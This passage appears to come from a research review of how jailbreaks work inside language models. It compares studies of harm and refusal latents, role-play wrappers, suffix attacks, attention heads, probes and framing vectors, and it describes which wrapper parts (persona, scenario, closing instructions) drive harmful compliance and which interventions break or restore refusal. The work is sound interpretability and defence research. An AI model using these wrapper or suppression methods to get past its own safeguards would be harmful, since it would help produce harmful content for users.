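Yeo and colleagues traced most of the large changes in the harm latents to the template tokens at the end of the prompt. They suggest that some of Gemma's harm latents act on refusal directly, which fits their earlier finding that suppressing category-specific latents produced more jailbreaks in Gemma than in Llama. It also means that much of the 0.49 may not be a loss of recognition, because a latent that activates just before the answer and promotes refusal is hard to tell from a refusal latent, even if it is labelled a harm latent.

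Their other explanation is that trigger words are missing, since the adversarial prompts replace harmful verbs with milder ones. Four printed examples fit this loosely. The refusal latents fell by 0.95 and 0.91 in two prompts that swap objectionable terms for neutral ones, but by only 0.45 in one that sets the request in an imaginary world and still names the dangerous practice. However, both models were given the same kind of rewrites, so missing words alone don't explain why Llama's harm latents hardly changed.

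The dictionaries may contribute to the difference. Gemma's has 32 latents per activation dimension, and Llama's has 8. Latents in a relatively larger dictionary are often more specialised, so Gemma's could be more sensitive to a change of verb. Repeating the measurement on each model with dictionaries of several sizes could separate the model's effect from the dictionary's.

### Suffixes that leave the request unchanged

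A suffix attack avoids the problem of changed words because it only adds text after the request. Yeo and colleagues found that the standard optimised suffixes did not work against either model, so they used readable ones from a public collection, with framing words such as "fictional" and "satirical". The full suffix lowered the activation of the refusal latents by 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama, compared with 0.50 and 0.49 when the harm latents were suppressed directly.

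Adding the suffix lowered the refusal latents but left every harm latent on the request tokens unchanged, because the suffix comes after those tokens. This is cleaner evidence than the paraphrases provide, but it does not show what happened to harm latents on later tokens. The figures also describe the effect of adding a suffix, not specifically the cases where the model complied.

Yeo and colleagues also added the suffix one token at a time. In one example with Gemma, the word "fictional" sharply lowered the refusal latents. Suppressing the harm latents then lowered the refusal latents much less than before. The researchers infer that some suffix tokens affect the refusal latents in much the same way as suppressing the harm latents does.

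A simpler explanation is that little activation was left to remove. SAE latents cannot go below zero, so after a suffix removes a fraction $u$ of the refusal activation, any further intervention can remove at most $1-u$, or 0.28 when $u = 0.72$. Dividing the further drop by the remaining activation would show whether the harm latents had lost influence. In Llama, the suffix tokens with the largest effects were also harder to interpret.

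### Harmfulness and refusal scores under attack

Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks with whole activations rather than latents. They had found that activations group mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the user's message and mainly by refusal at the last assistant-start token. To score a new prompt, they compared its activation $h$ in each layer $l$ with the average for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones:

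$$s^{(l)}(h) = \cos\big(h, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

Averaging this over all layers at the last token of the message gives a harmfulness score, which is positive when the activation is closer to typical harmful requests. The same calculation at the last assistant-start token, with averages for refused and accepted requests, gives a refusal score.

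Under optimised suffixes and jailbreak templates, the refusal score was generally negative while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Under persuasion, the harmfulness score was sometimes negative too. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that still had a positive harmfulness score.

| Model | Suffix | Template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
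| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |

In the suffix results, the last token of the message belongs to the suffix, so the information about harm found there must have come from the request, past a string of unrelated tokens.

The type of attack doesn't determine which pattern occurs. Persuasion left the harmfulness score positive in 42% to 75% of cases, and templates made it negative in almost half of cases on Qwen2. The same attack can therefore produce both patterns on one model, and averaging over its cases would hide this.

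Counting positive scores can also miss a large drop in the harmfulness signal. If a plain request scored 0.40 and its jailbroken version 0.05, both would count as harmful. Zhao and colleagues set the boundary at zero because this assigns each prompt to the nearer average, but they say the model's own boundary may lie elsewhere. Comparing each jailbroken prompt's score with that of the plain request would show how much recognition the attack removes.

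Another experiment separated harm from refusal by changing the model instead of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training set, but the harmfulness score of those requests, which is based on the model's representation at the end of the message, hardly changed.

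### Role-play around matched requests

Zhao and colleagues compared jailbroken prompts with ordinary harmful and harmless ones, so their scores include any effect of the jailbreak's wording. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, removed much of this effect by testing harmful and harmless requests both plain and inside the same wrapper. They wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measured directions rather than latents.

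The four wrappers set the request in professional scenes such as a military briefing or a historical case study. Each contains a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and output. Across four models and two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, refusal rates for the unwrapped requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%. With the wrappers, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

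For a given layer and group of tokens, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average activation on the harmless requests from the average on the harmful ones. They did this once for plain prompts, which gives a reference $r$, and once for wrapped prompts, which gives $\delta$. They then measured how much of the reference survives in the wrapper:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

A value of 1 means that harmful and harmless requests differ as much along $r$ as they did without the wrapper, and 0 means that they no longer differ along it. The table shows averages over the last quarter of the layers for AdvBench. The model refused "reversed" requests when they were plain but not when they were wrapped, and it refused "retained" requests in both forms.

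| Model | Request tokens, reversed | Request tokens, retained | Assistant-start tokens, reversed | Assistant-start tokens, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On the request tokens, the wrapper removed at most about a quarter of the difference. In two of the three models, it removed no more from reversed requests than from retained ones. The value on the assistant-start tokens distinguishes successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Results on HarmBench were similar. For reversed requests, the value was 0.79–0.85 on the request tokens and 0.17–0.25 on the assistant-start tokens, while retained requests had 0.35–0.40 on the assistant-start tokens. A fourth model, Qwen3 14B, had a similar drop between the two positions but no retained refusals for comparison.

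On AdvBench, the difference on the assistant-start tokens shrank by more than two thirds even when the model still refused. This fall cannot fully explain why an attack succeeds, because most of it also occurs in failed attacks. Some of it may be unrelated to harm. The wrapper gives the model much more text to summarise before it answers, which might shrink the difference between any two requests. Comparing two harmless requests on different topics, such as pancakes and bicycles, inside the same wrapper could test this.

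Some retained groups are also tiny. With one wrapper, Llama still refused only 4 of 457 eligible AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same reference for both groups and excluding the smallest groups, and the gap between reversed and retained requests remained.

The wrapper's closing instructions come after the request and cannot affect its tokens, so part of the stability of those tokens is guaranteed by the design. The design could also make the wrapper look more powerful than it is on Llama and Qwen, because the plain prompts included a system message, a general instruction placed before the conversation, and the wrapped prompts did not. The comparison on these two models therefore mixes the effect of adding the wrapper with that of removing the system message. Gemma shows the same pattern, although it had no system message in either condition because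 its template does not accept one.

### What the closing instructions change

A separate experiment avoids the system-message problem and gives stronger evidence that refusal can fail after the request. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions under the same system-message policy. The percentages are averages over three models, both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

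| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Closing instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

Adding the closing instructions to a prompt that already has the scenario raises harmful compliance from 19.3% to 65.8%. The two prompts are identical up to the end of the request, so the activations on the request tokens are identical too. A change in how the model represents harm on those tokens therefore cannot explain the 46.5-point increase. The model could still reassess the request on later tokens, for example if the closing instructions make it look like an exercise. The failure would then partly be a failure to recognise harm on those later tokens.

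An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and it marked many of its decisions as uncertain. The large increase remains even if all the uncertain decisions are counted in the least favourable way, but smaller differences between the combinations disappear.

### Restoring the refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the change on the assistant-start tokens matters for the answer. They added the missing difference back to every assistant-start token of a wrapped harmful prompt, in one layer at a time and with strength $\alpha$:

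$$x' = x + \alpha\,(r - \delta)$$

The vector $r - \delta$ reverses the part of the wrapper's effect that is specific to harmful requests. It is the whole-activation counterpart of the four-prompt quantity $I_k$, with the opposite sign.

When the repair used the best layer and strength for each wrapper, Llama refused 100% of the requests it had refused before the wrapper was added but not after. On AdvBench, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of such requests and Qwen 2.5 refused 71% to 100%. On Qwen3, the repair restored nearly all refusals in two wrappers but raised the refusal rate by only 0.2 percentage points in the military one, though the researchers tried just one strength on that model. In the opposite test, on plain prompts, removing or reversing the component along $r$ stopped refusal in up to 96.8% of cases.

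These results show that activations on the assistant-start tokens can control refusal. They don't show how well the repair would work on new requests, because Chowdhury and colleagues tested the vectors on the same requests they used to build them and reported the best of many settings.

The repair may also work by making the model refuse everything. A related experiment used new requests and a different vector, which shifted activations towards their average on prompts without the scenario. It lowered harmful compliance by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 and 87.4 points. Adding the repair vector to harmless wrapped prompts would show whether it has the same side effect.

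### Attention heads that respond differently to attacks

If harm is still detectable at the request's tokens but the refusal weakens before the answer, attention may be responsible, since it carries information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads, which read from earlier tokens in different ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three heads in layer 15 with what those heads produced without the scenario. Harmful compliance on 258 requests fell by 56.2 percentage points, while the reverse replacement raised it by only 20.5 points. The experiment shows that these heads influence the answer, but not that they carry information about harm.

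In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) compared how attention heads respond to plain and jailbroken requests in Llama 2 Chat 7B and Llama 3 Instruct 8B. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attack. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, so the results describe only the few attacks that worked.

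They started from the refusal direction in a middle layer and traced it backwards through the weights of the attention heads. For each head, this gives a direction $r_{\text{head}}$ in the head's output along which it would contribute to the refusal direction later. The head's score on a prompt is the dot product

$$s = o \cdot r_{\text{head}}$$

where $o$ is the head's output at the end of the instruction. The calculation treats the path between layers as linear and leaves out the MLP blocks, so it estimates a head's contribution rather than measuring it exactly.

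Yin and colleagues looked for attention heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than half. Under attack, some of these heads, mostly in early layers, scored much lower. Others, in middle layers, stayed strongly active and scored higher than they did on plain harmful requests. Successful attacks therefore suppressed only some of the heads that contribute to the refusal direction.

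Intervening on 8 of the suppressible heads made the models comply with more than 95% of plain requests that they would normally refuse. Losing those heads is therefore enough to break refusal, though real attacks may also work in other ways. Removing the heads that stay active substantially weakened the refusal direction in the middle layers, so these heads help sustain it.

It is less clear whether the active heads carry information about harm. Yin and colleagues traced the suppression of the early heads to the tokens of the attack template, but the heads that stayed active responded even more strongly to those same tokens. They could be detecting suspicious instructions, such as demands to ignore rules, rather than the harmful request. The refusal direction also mixes harm with refusal. Again, there is no control that places harmless requests in the same attack templates. If the heads responded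 just as strongly to those, they would be detecting the attack rather than the harmful request.

### Harm signals during the answer

Every measurement so far comes from the prompt. *HARC* extends the comparison to the answer, using directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its prompt-side results for successful attacks on Llama differ by attack type:

| Attack | Harmfulness direction, prompt | Refusal direction, prompt | Both directions, answer |
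|---|---|---|---|
| Persona wrapper | active | suppressed | strong |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | suppressed | active | strong |
| Request hidden in code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

At the prompt, only the persona wrapper fits the pattern of recognised harm and failed refusal. The code attack looks like a failure to recognise harm, at least until the answer begins. PAIR fits neither pattern, since the model complied even though the prompt was active along the refusal direction. These measurements come from layer 27 of 32, where a direction may influence the answer less than in the middle layers, so activity along the refusal direction there does not mean that refusal is effective.

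To measure harm in the answer, the researchers averaged activations over its first 32 tokens. They built one direction from the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and another from the difference between refusals and harmful answers. They got harmful answers to plain requests by removing the refusal direction from the model. Under all three attacks, answers moved away from harmless ones along both directions, and the code attack moved them least.

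*HARC* interprets this as the model recognising harmful content while writing it, when it is too late to change course. This resembles the acrostic example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for bomb-making became active only after the model had written out the word. But harmful answers contain harmful words, and the model will represent those words as it reads them back. The plots also show each attack's signal at its peak token, which makes the signal look stronger than it is across the whole answer.

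The refusal signal during compliant answers is harder to explain. The direction separates refusals from harmful answers, so harmful answers should score low on it. The high score might reflect warnings or disclaimers in the answers, or the peak token might not be representative of the whole answer. In either case, the model complied despite a high score on this direction.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models so that harmful requests would activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions, in the prompt and in the answer. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen. But the training also rewarded the models for writing refusals to harmful requests, which could improve safety by itself, so the drop is weaker evidence for a broken link between harm and refusal. The relevant comparison is the same training without the objective of activating the two directions.

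### Does a decodable signal mean recognition?

All these studies infer recognition of harm from a signal decoded from the model's activations. That signal could simply reflect the words of the request. If a wrapper leaves "poison" in the prompt, the activations will contain information about poison, and a classifier can learn that such words go with harmful requests. This can happen even if the model did not judge the request harmful or use that information when choosing its answer.

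Chowdhury and colleagues' matched requests rule out topic and wrapper as explanations for the signal, but not wording, because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart must differ in some words. It would help to add harmless requests that contain the harmful words, such as a question about how to store rat poison safely. If the signal also appears for these requests, it reflects vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues used harmless XSTest questions of this type, which contain verbs such as "kill" in innocent senses. On average, the questions that the models wrongly refused were closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones at the last token of the message. This is evidence that the harmfulness score reflects more than trigger words.

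This does not show that the score measures harm in general. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations, using averages built from their usual harmful requests. It identified only 34.0% of the unsafe prompts on Qwen2 and 31.7% on Llama 3. On a content moderation dataset, the Qwen2 score detected between 20% and 51% of examples, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from that dataset to the harmful average raised these figures to between 83% and 95%, so the activations did contain the information that the original score missed.

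One reason is that models represent different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. A low harmfulness score under a jailbreak may therefore miss harm that the model does represent, if the rewrite moved the request towards a kind of harm, or a style of text, that the average direction doesn't cover. A high score may also be wrong, because it may reflect only the words in the request.

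Showing that the model uses the information requires changing it and observing the result. Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore influences the model's judgement about harm, which is much closer to recognition than a classifier's score.

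This test still differs from a jailbreak because it used plain requests and asked the model a direct question about harm. The model might judge harm only when asked. The researchers also applied the two interventions to different tokens. They applied the harmfulness direction only before the question, but the refusal direction to the whole input, because it had little effect otherwise. They also had to adapt the question to each model, since smaller models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

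Some evidence comes from written reasoning rather than probing. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which models in role-play settings acknowledged the safety risk in their reasoning but complied anyway. Written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, but in these cases the model at least stated the judgement itself, without a researcher having to decode it.

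An experiment on the jailbroken prompt itself would change the harm latents on the request tokens, then measure whether the model refuses and how it answers a question about harm. If lowering the latents changes the answer, the model was using them to judge harm. If raising them well above their values on the plain request does not restore refusal, but raising the refusal latents does, the link between the harm and refusal latents has failed. If raising the harm latents does restore refusal, the link still works and the harm signal was too weak for that prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* hints at this second outcome, since adding its harm direction restored most refusals. But adding the direction also had a side effect on harmless requests, so the experiment needs harm latents that do not affect them.

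## When role-play and format latents switch on

The sections above cover whether a jailbreak removes the model's recognition of harm or the refusal that should follow. A jailbreak wrapper also adds text, which activates latents that the plain request does not. For example, a prompt about a cook in a play activates theatre latents whether the cook is making pancakes or poison. Showing that such latents cause a jailbreak requires knowing when they activate in ordinary use and whether the model would still comply without them.

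### Latents for immersed role-play

The most detailed evidence on role-play latents comes from *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which examined how a chat model represents who is speaking but didn't test jailbreaks. Gemma 3 4B answered as the usual assistant, answered as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. The 42,500 prompts were everyday messages that express an emotion and requests for stories about everyday things.

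They used SAEs with about 65,000 latents at an early, a middle and a late layer. They recorded which latents were active on the template tokens between the user's message and the answer, on "you" in the message and on "I" in the answer. After dropping latents that were rarely active, they dropped those that were about equally common in every setting. If $f_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$ on which a latent is active, its evenness over the six categories (the assistant, four characters and stories) is the normalised entropy

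$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} q_c \log q_c, \qquad q_c = \frac{f_c}{\sum_{c'} f_{c'}}$$

They discarded latents with $H$ above 0.95. A latent active on every role-play and story prompt but never for the assistant has an $H$ of 0.90, so this cutoff does not remove it.

Next, Danilov and colleagues checked whether the latents depended on the template wording. They changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as", reworded the request for a story, and also gave the model the opening of a story to continue. They dropped template-token latents that did not survive the rewording, since these probably responded to particular words. Finally, they kept only latents that changed the model's text consistently when steered, which left 529 across the three layers.

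About 60% of the latents found only in stories were active when the user asked for a story but not when the model continued an existing opening. These latents seem to respond more to the request for a story than to fiction itself. Two jailbreaks that use fiction could therefore activate quite different latents. Format latents also change in ordinary use. In each layer, 23% to 32% of the latents kept mainly affected paragraphing, punctuation or grammar.

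Two of Gemma's early latents separated the assistant from the other settings especially well. One, the onset latent, is active on only 1–3% of tokens, mainly just before the answer. The other, the speech latent, stays active while a character speaks. Danilov and colleagues found a similar latent in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, which they call a gate. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each latent was active on at least one token.

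| Setting | Gemma, onset latent | Gemma, speech latent | Llama, gate latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Janitor | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| English teacher | 98.3 | 45.0 | 99.8 |
| Robot | 90.8 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| Dog | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Story on request | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Story continued from an opening | 20.5 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

They link these latents to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of as an assistant describing one. Of the four characters, the English teacher activates Gemma's speech latent least often, which fits their finding that her style is closest to the assistant's.

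Role-playing a friendly chat with a dog is thus enough to activate these latents. A role-play jailbreak may activate them too, but so does any role-play prompt, so their activation does not indicate whether the request is harmful.

### Steering between assistant and character

Danilov and colleagues tested what the latents do by steering the model with each one on every token, at plus or minus twice the latent's highest recorded activation. Raising the onset or speech latent made the text more literary and gave characters more depth. Lowering either one brought back the assistant's usual opening remarks and made the text read like an assistant trying to portray a character. Lowering both together had the strongest effect.

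They also measured the change inside the model. They took the difference between average activations in role-play and in ordinary assistant answers as a direction, then steered 11 latents, including these two, and measured how far activations moved along it. Raising a latent generally moved activations towards role-play, and lowering it moved them towards the assistant. At most later layers the p-value was below $10^{-6}$, but this reflects how consistent the shift was across 40 prompts, not how large it was. At each latent's best layer, the effect was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for random latents. If the effects of random latents are roughly normally distributed, about one in six random latents would match or exceed the weakest of the 11.

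As a better control for the effect on the text, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions in each layer. Of these, 40% to 72% changed the text consistently enough to pass their filter, but none made a character revert to the assistant.

The study also suggests that role-play resembles the assistant setting more than stories do. Role-play prompts shared 24 to 44 of the selected latents per layer with the assistant setting, while stories shared only one to seven. Latents for the assistant's habits, such as reassuring the user or offering help, were often active in role-play but almost never in stories. If refusing harmful requests were one of these habits, a story should disrupt it more than a persona does, but the habits that Danilov and colleagues identified do not include refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues found that wrapping a request in a persona alone or a scenario alone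 had similarly small effects on harmful compliance. This finding offers little support for the prediction, though their scenarios were professional rather than fictional.

### Role-play latents without a role-play prompt

Gemma's speech latent was sometimes active when nobody had asked for role-play or a story. It was active most often for messages expressing stress (23%) and anger (16.2%). In such cases the model's replies could become theatrical and include stage directions.

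Danilov and colleagues then ran 10-turn conversations in which another model played the user. Twelve conversations began with an emotional message and 12 with a neutral one. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's speech latent was active from the first answer, averaging 72% of its usual role-play level. Llama's gate latent started at zero and reached its role-play level by the fourth turn. Both latents stayed close to zero in the neutral conversations.

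A persuasion attack that appeals to emotion might activate role-play latents even if it contains no role-play. In an attack over several turns, their activation could also rise gradually without any single message setting up a role-play frame. Danilov and colleagues did not test either case.

The researchers came closest to jailbreaks in three of Llama's emotional conversations, where the model kept repeating safety refusals. They suggest that refusal may override immersion. If the gate latent was active in those conversations, immersion alone does not prevent refusal, but three conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

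### Separating the goal from the framing

Danilov and colleagues had framing without harmful requests. Farzam and colleagues combined the two, although with their dense goal and framing vectors instead of SAE latents. They start from a model of choice adapted from research on how framing affects people. A request has rewards $r$ and penalties $b$, each a list with one number per consideration, and the framing $F$ determines how much weight $\omega(F)$ each consideration gets:

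$$\Pi = \omega(F)^{\top}(r - b)$$

The language model complies if $\Pi$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, and a request scores +3 for usefulness and −5 for harm. With both weights at 1, $\Pi = 3 - 5 = -2$ and the model refuses. If a story leaves the harm score at −5 but reduces its weight to 0.4, $\Pi = 3 - 2 = 1$ and the model complies.

On this account, a model still detects harm when a request is framed, but the detection has less influence on its answer. That would match the pattern in which models detect harm but do not refuse. But Farzam and colleagues use the account to motivate their method and do not test whether models make decisions this way.

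In their dataset, GPT-4.1 varied either the goal or the framing of a prompt. The dataset includes harmful and harmless requests in similar frames, as well as the same goals with no frame. The frames match in story and tone but not word for word, so a latent that responds to a particular phrase could activate differently on two prompts counted as having the same frame.

For an activation $x$ with goal vector $v_G$ and framing vector $v_F$, the main training objective has three parts:

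$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle v_G, v_F\rangle^2\big] + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\|\hat{x}(v_G, v_F) - x\|_2^2$$

The contrast term pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing, and pushes the others apart. The middle term penalises overlap between $v_G$ and $v_F$, and the last term ensures that together they still describe the original activation. Farzam and colleagues do not aim for zero overlap, because some goals fit naturally into only some framings.

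The earlier figures for Llama 3 8B showed that the framing vector still contains a lot of information about the goal. The result for Mistral 7B is unclear because two of the paper's tables disagree. In one, framing explains 23% of the variance in the framing vector and the goal explains 19%. In the other, they explain 25% and 26%, which would mean no separation.

This affects how to interpret their jailbreak detector, which flags prompts whose framing vectors are unusual compared with those of harmless prompts. A vector containing only framing could not distinguish harmful from harmless requests if their frames were identical. So where the detector works, either the frames differ or the vector still carries information about the goal, and both are possible in this dataset.

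Goal and framing information also peaked at different depths within the later half of the models, the part examined. A study that measures only one layer could therefore find a clear framing signal and a weak harm signal, or the reverse, only because of the layer chosen.

### Do different attacks share prompt features?

If jailbreaks worked by activating a common set of framing latents, a classifier trained on some attacks should also detect others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this with probes, which were classifiers trained on whole activations rather than latents. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and trained the probes to predict, from the activations at the prompt's last token, whether an attack would succeed.

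When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the 10 most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the one left out. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often below chance. The probes transferred better only on Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

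Another explanation is that a probe could predict success by identifying the attack, without detecting why it works, because success rates varied greatly between attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%. If one attack succeeded 90% of the time and another 10%, always predicting success for the first and failure for the second would be right in 90% of cases. A probe that relied on this would be useless on an unfamiliar attack, even if all attacks shared a mechanism. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures *within* each attack would remove this shortcut.

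The result also seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that a steering vector from one kind of jailbreak makes others less effective. Both could be true if attacks start from different features but end in the same loss of refusal. But that shared loss should show at the last token, where Kirch and colleagues trained their probes. Either the shared loss is weaker than Ball and colleagues' results suggest, or the probes relied on easier clues. Kirch and colleagues say their probes may have missed shared features.

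They also used the probes to steer the model. With the nonlinear probes, they adjusted middle-layer activations until the probe's output moved towards success or failure. On 100 plain harmful requests, pushing towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing towards failure reduced it. So the probes had learned something that affects compliance. These requests had no wrapper, though, so the experiment does not show that a wrapper works by producing the same change.

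### Latents tied to harmful words

In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents but started from the harmful words in a prompt rather than its framing. Their 265 prompts came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and covered 14 kinds of harm. They call the prompts adversarial, but most are plain harmful requests without a jailbreak wrapper.

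For each prompt, Das and colleagues had a language model pick out the harmful terms in an unsafe answer. They turned each term into a direction and looked for tokens in the prompt whose activations pointed at least partly the same way. They then grouped the latents active on these tokens by three methods. The first clustered latents with similar activity over all the matching tokens. The second kept only small, tightly connected groups. The third used only the best-matching token.

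Das and colleagues amplified the top three latents of a group, one layer at a time, while Gemma 2 2B answered the prompt. Another model rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Starting from a single token raised harmfulness about as often as clustering over all matching tokens. They consider this their main result. The effect was strongest in the middle and late layers.

To see whether the latents transferred, they amplified the same groups while the model answered harmless rewrites of the prompts. The harm score rose in 17.4% of answers to the original prompts but only 6.0% of answers to the rewrites. They infer that the latents are largely specific to the harmful prompt. But a harmless request leaves less room for a harmful answer, so a gap would be likely even if the latents affected the model the same way in both cases. The rewrite also changes the request, but a test of framing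 has to keep the frame fixed.

These results may also be weak evidence about refusal, because the main model appears to be the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no refusal training. Das and colleagues repeated the experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found much weaker effects. With the method that kept small groups, the effect was larger for the harmless rewrites than for the originals. Some of the most effective latents in the smaller model were described as relating to weather forecasts or graphics programming. Amplifying random active latents by the same amount would show whether the link to harmful words matters.

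### Testing whether a framing latent causes compliance

Showing that a framing latent helps a jailbreak takes two steps. The first is to put a harmless request in the same frame, as in the four-prompt comparison. In that comparison, a latent that responds only to the frame has an $I_k$ close to zero.

The second step is to remove the latent's contribution while the model reads the jailbroken prompt, without changing a word of it. If the model now refuses, the latent may have been helping the jailbreak. The removal might also make the model refuse everything, so the harmless request needs the same treatment. With $R$ as the refusal rate for wrapped requests, the effect specific to harm is

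$$E = \big[R_{\text{harmful}}(\text{removed}) - R_{\text{harmful}}(\text{intact})\big] - \big[R_{\text{harmless}}(\text{removed}) - R_{\text{harmless}}(\text{intact})\big]$$

The table gives invented refusal rates in per cent for three possible outcomes.

| Invented example | Harmful, intact | Harmful, removed | Harmless, intact | Harmless, removed | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent helps the jailbreak | 5 | 65 | 2 | 4 | 58 |
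| Removal causes refusal in general | 5 | 65 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Latent only accompanies the frame | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Swain and Dutta propose that story latents suppress a latent needed for refusal, which predicts the top row. The harmless answers should also still follow the frame, because removing every latent that the wrapper activates would amount to deleting the wrapper, and the model is already known to refuse more often without it. The result would be informative if the model still wrote the harmless story but refused the harmful one.

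If removing a latent has no effect, that is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. In a preliminary check by Danilov and colleagues, removing a single latent rarely changed behaviour they knew it was tied to. Other latents can carry the same information, and the model can recover it from other tokens. They therefore relied on steering. A jailbreak study could remove groups of latents and compare the result with removing the same number of other latents that are active on the wrapper. It could also activate the framing latents on the plain request and see whether refusals fall.

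None of these four studies ran both steps with SAE latents.

| Study | What they examined | Same frame around harmless requests | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilov and colleagues | SAE latents | Yes, but no harmful requests for comparison | Steered framing latents on harmless prompts |
| Farzam and colleagues | Trained goal and framing vectors | Yes, with approximate matches | None on framing |
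| Kirch and colleagues | Probes on whole activations | No | Steered with probes on plain harmful requests |
| Das and colleagues | SAE latents | No, they rewrote the request | Amplified latents tied to harmful words |

Chowdhury and colleagues came closer when they shifted whole activations towards the average for prompts without the scenario. In Gemma, this reduced harmful compliance but increased refusals of harmless requests by more, which resembles the middle row of the invented table. Shifting whole activations also alters whatever else changes with the scenario, so removing individual framing latents could still give a different result.

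## Latents that hold other latents down

In an October 2026 preprint, Swain and Dutta propose that a framing latent could cause compliance by suppressing a latent that the model needs for refusal. They observe that a latent can be inactive either because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other active latents cancel the input that would. On their account, a harmful request set in a story still contains what would normally activate the refusal latent, but the story latents push that latent below its threshold.

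*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes latents suppressing other latents outside jailbreaks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar people and things suppress latents for being unable to answer a question. Explaining why the model answers a question about a famous athlete therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" latents stayed inactive, which a graph of active latents doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. They left open how to find such latents among the millions that are inactive on any given prompt.

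### Drive and suppression

An attribution edge measures how strongly one latent affects another's input. When transcoder latent $s$ is active, it adds its decoder direction $d_s$ to the residual stream. A latent $f$ in a later layer computes its input from the residual stream with its encoder vector $e_f$. The edge between them is

$$w_{s\to f} = d_s \cdot e_f$$

If the edge is positive, $s$ promotes $f$, and if it is negative, $s$ suppresses $f$. Swain and Dutta count as suppressors of $f$ on a prompt $P$ all active latents whose edge to $f$ is below −0.01. Call this set $S_P(f)$. The suppression strength adds up their effects, with $\bar a_s(P)$ as the average activation of $s$ over the prompt's tokens:

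$$\gamma_f(P) = -\sum_{s \in S_P(f)} \bar a_s(P)\,w_{s\to f}$$

The minus sign makes the total positive, since all these edges are negative.

Encoder alignment is meant to measure how strongly the prompt drives the latent. It uses $\bar r(P)$, the residual stream at the latent's layer, averaged over the tokens:

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar r(P)$$

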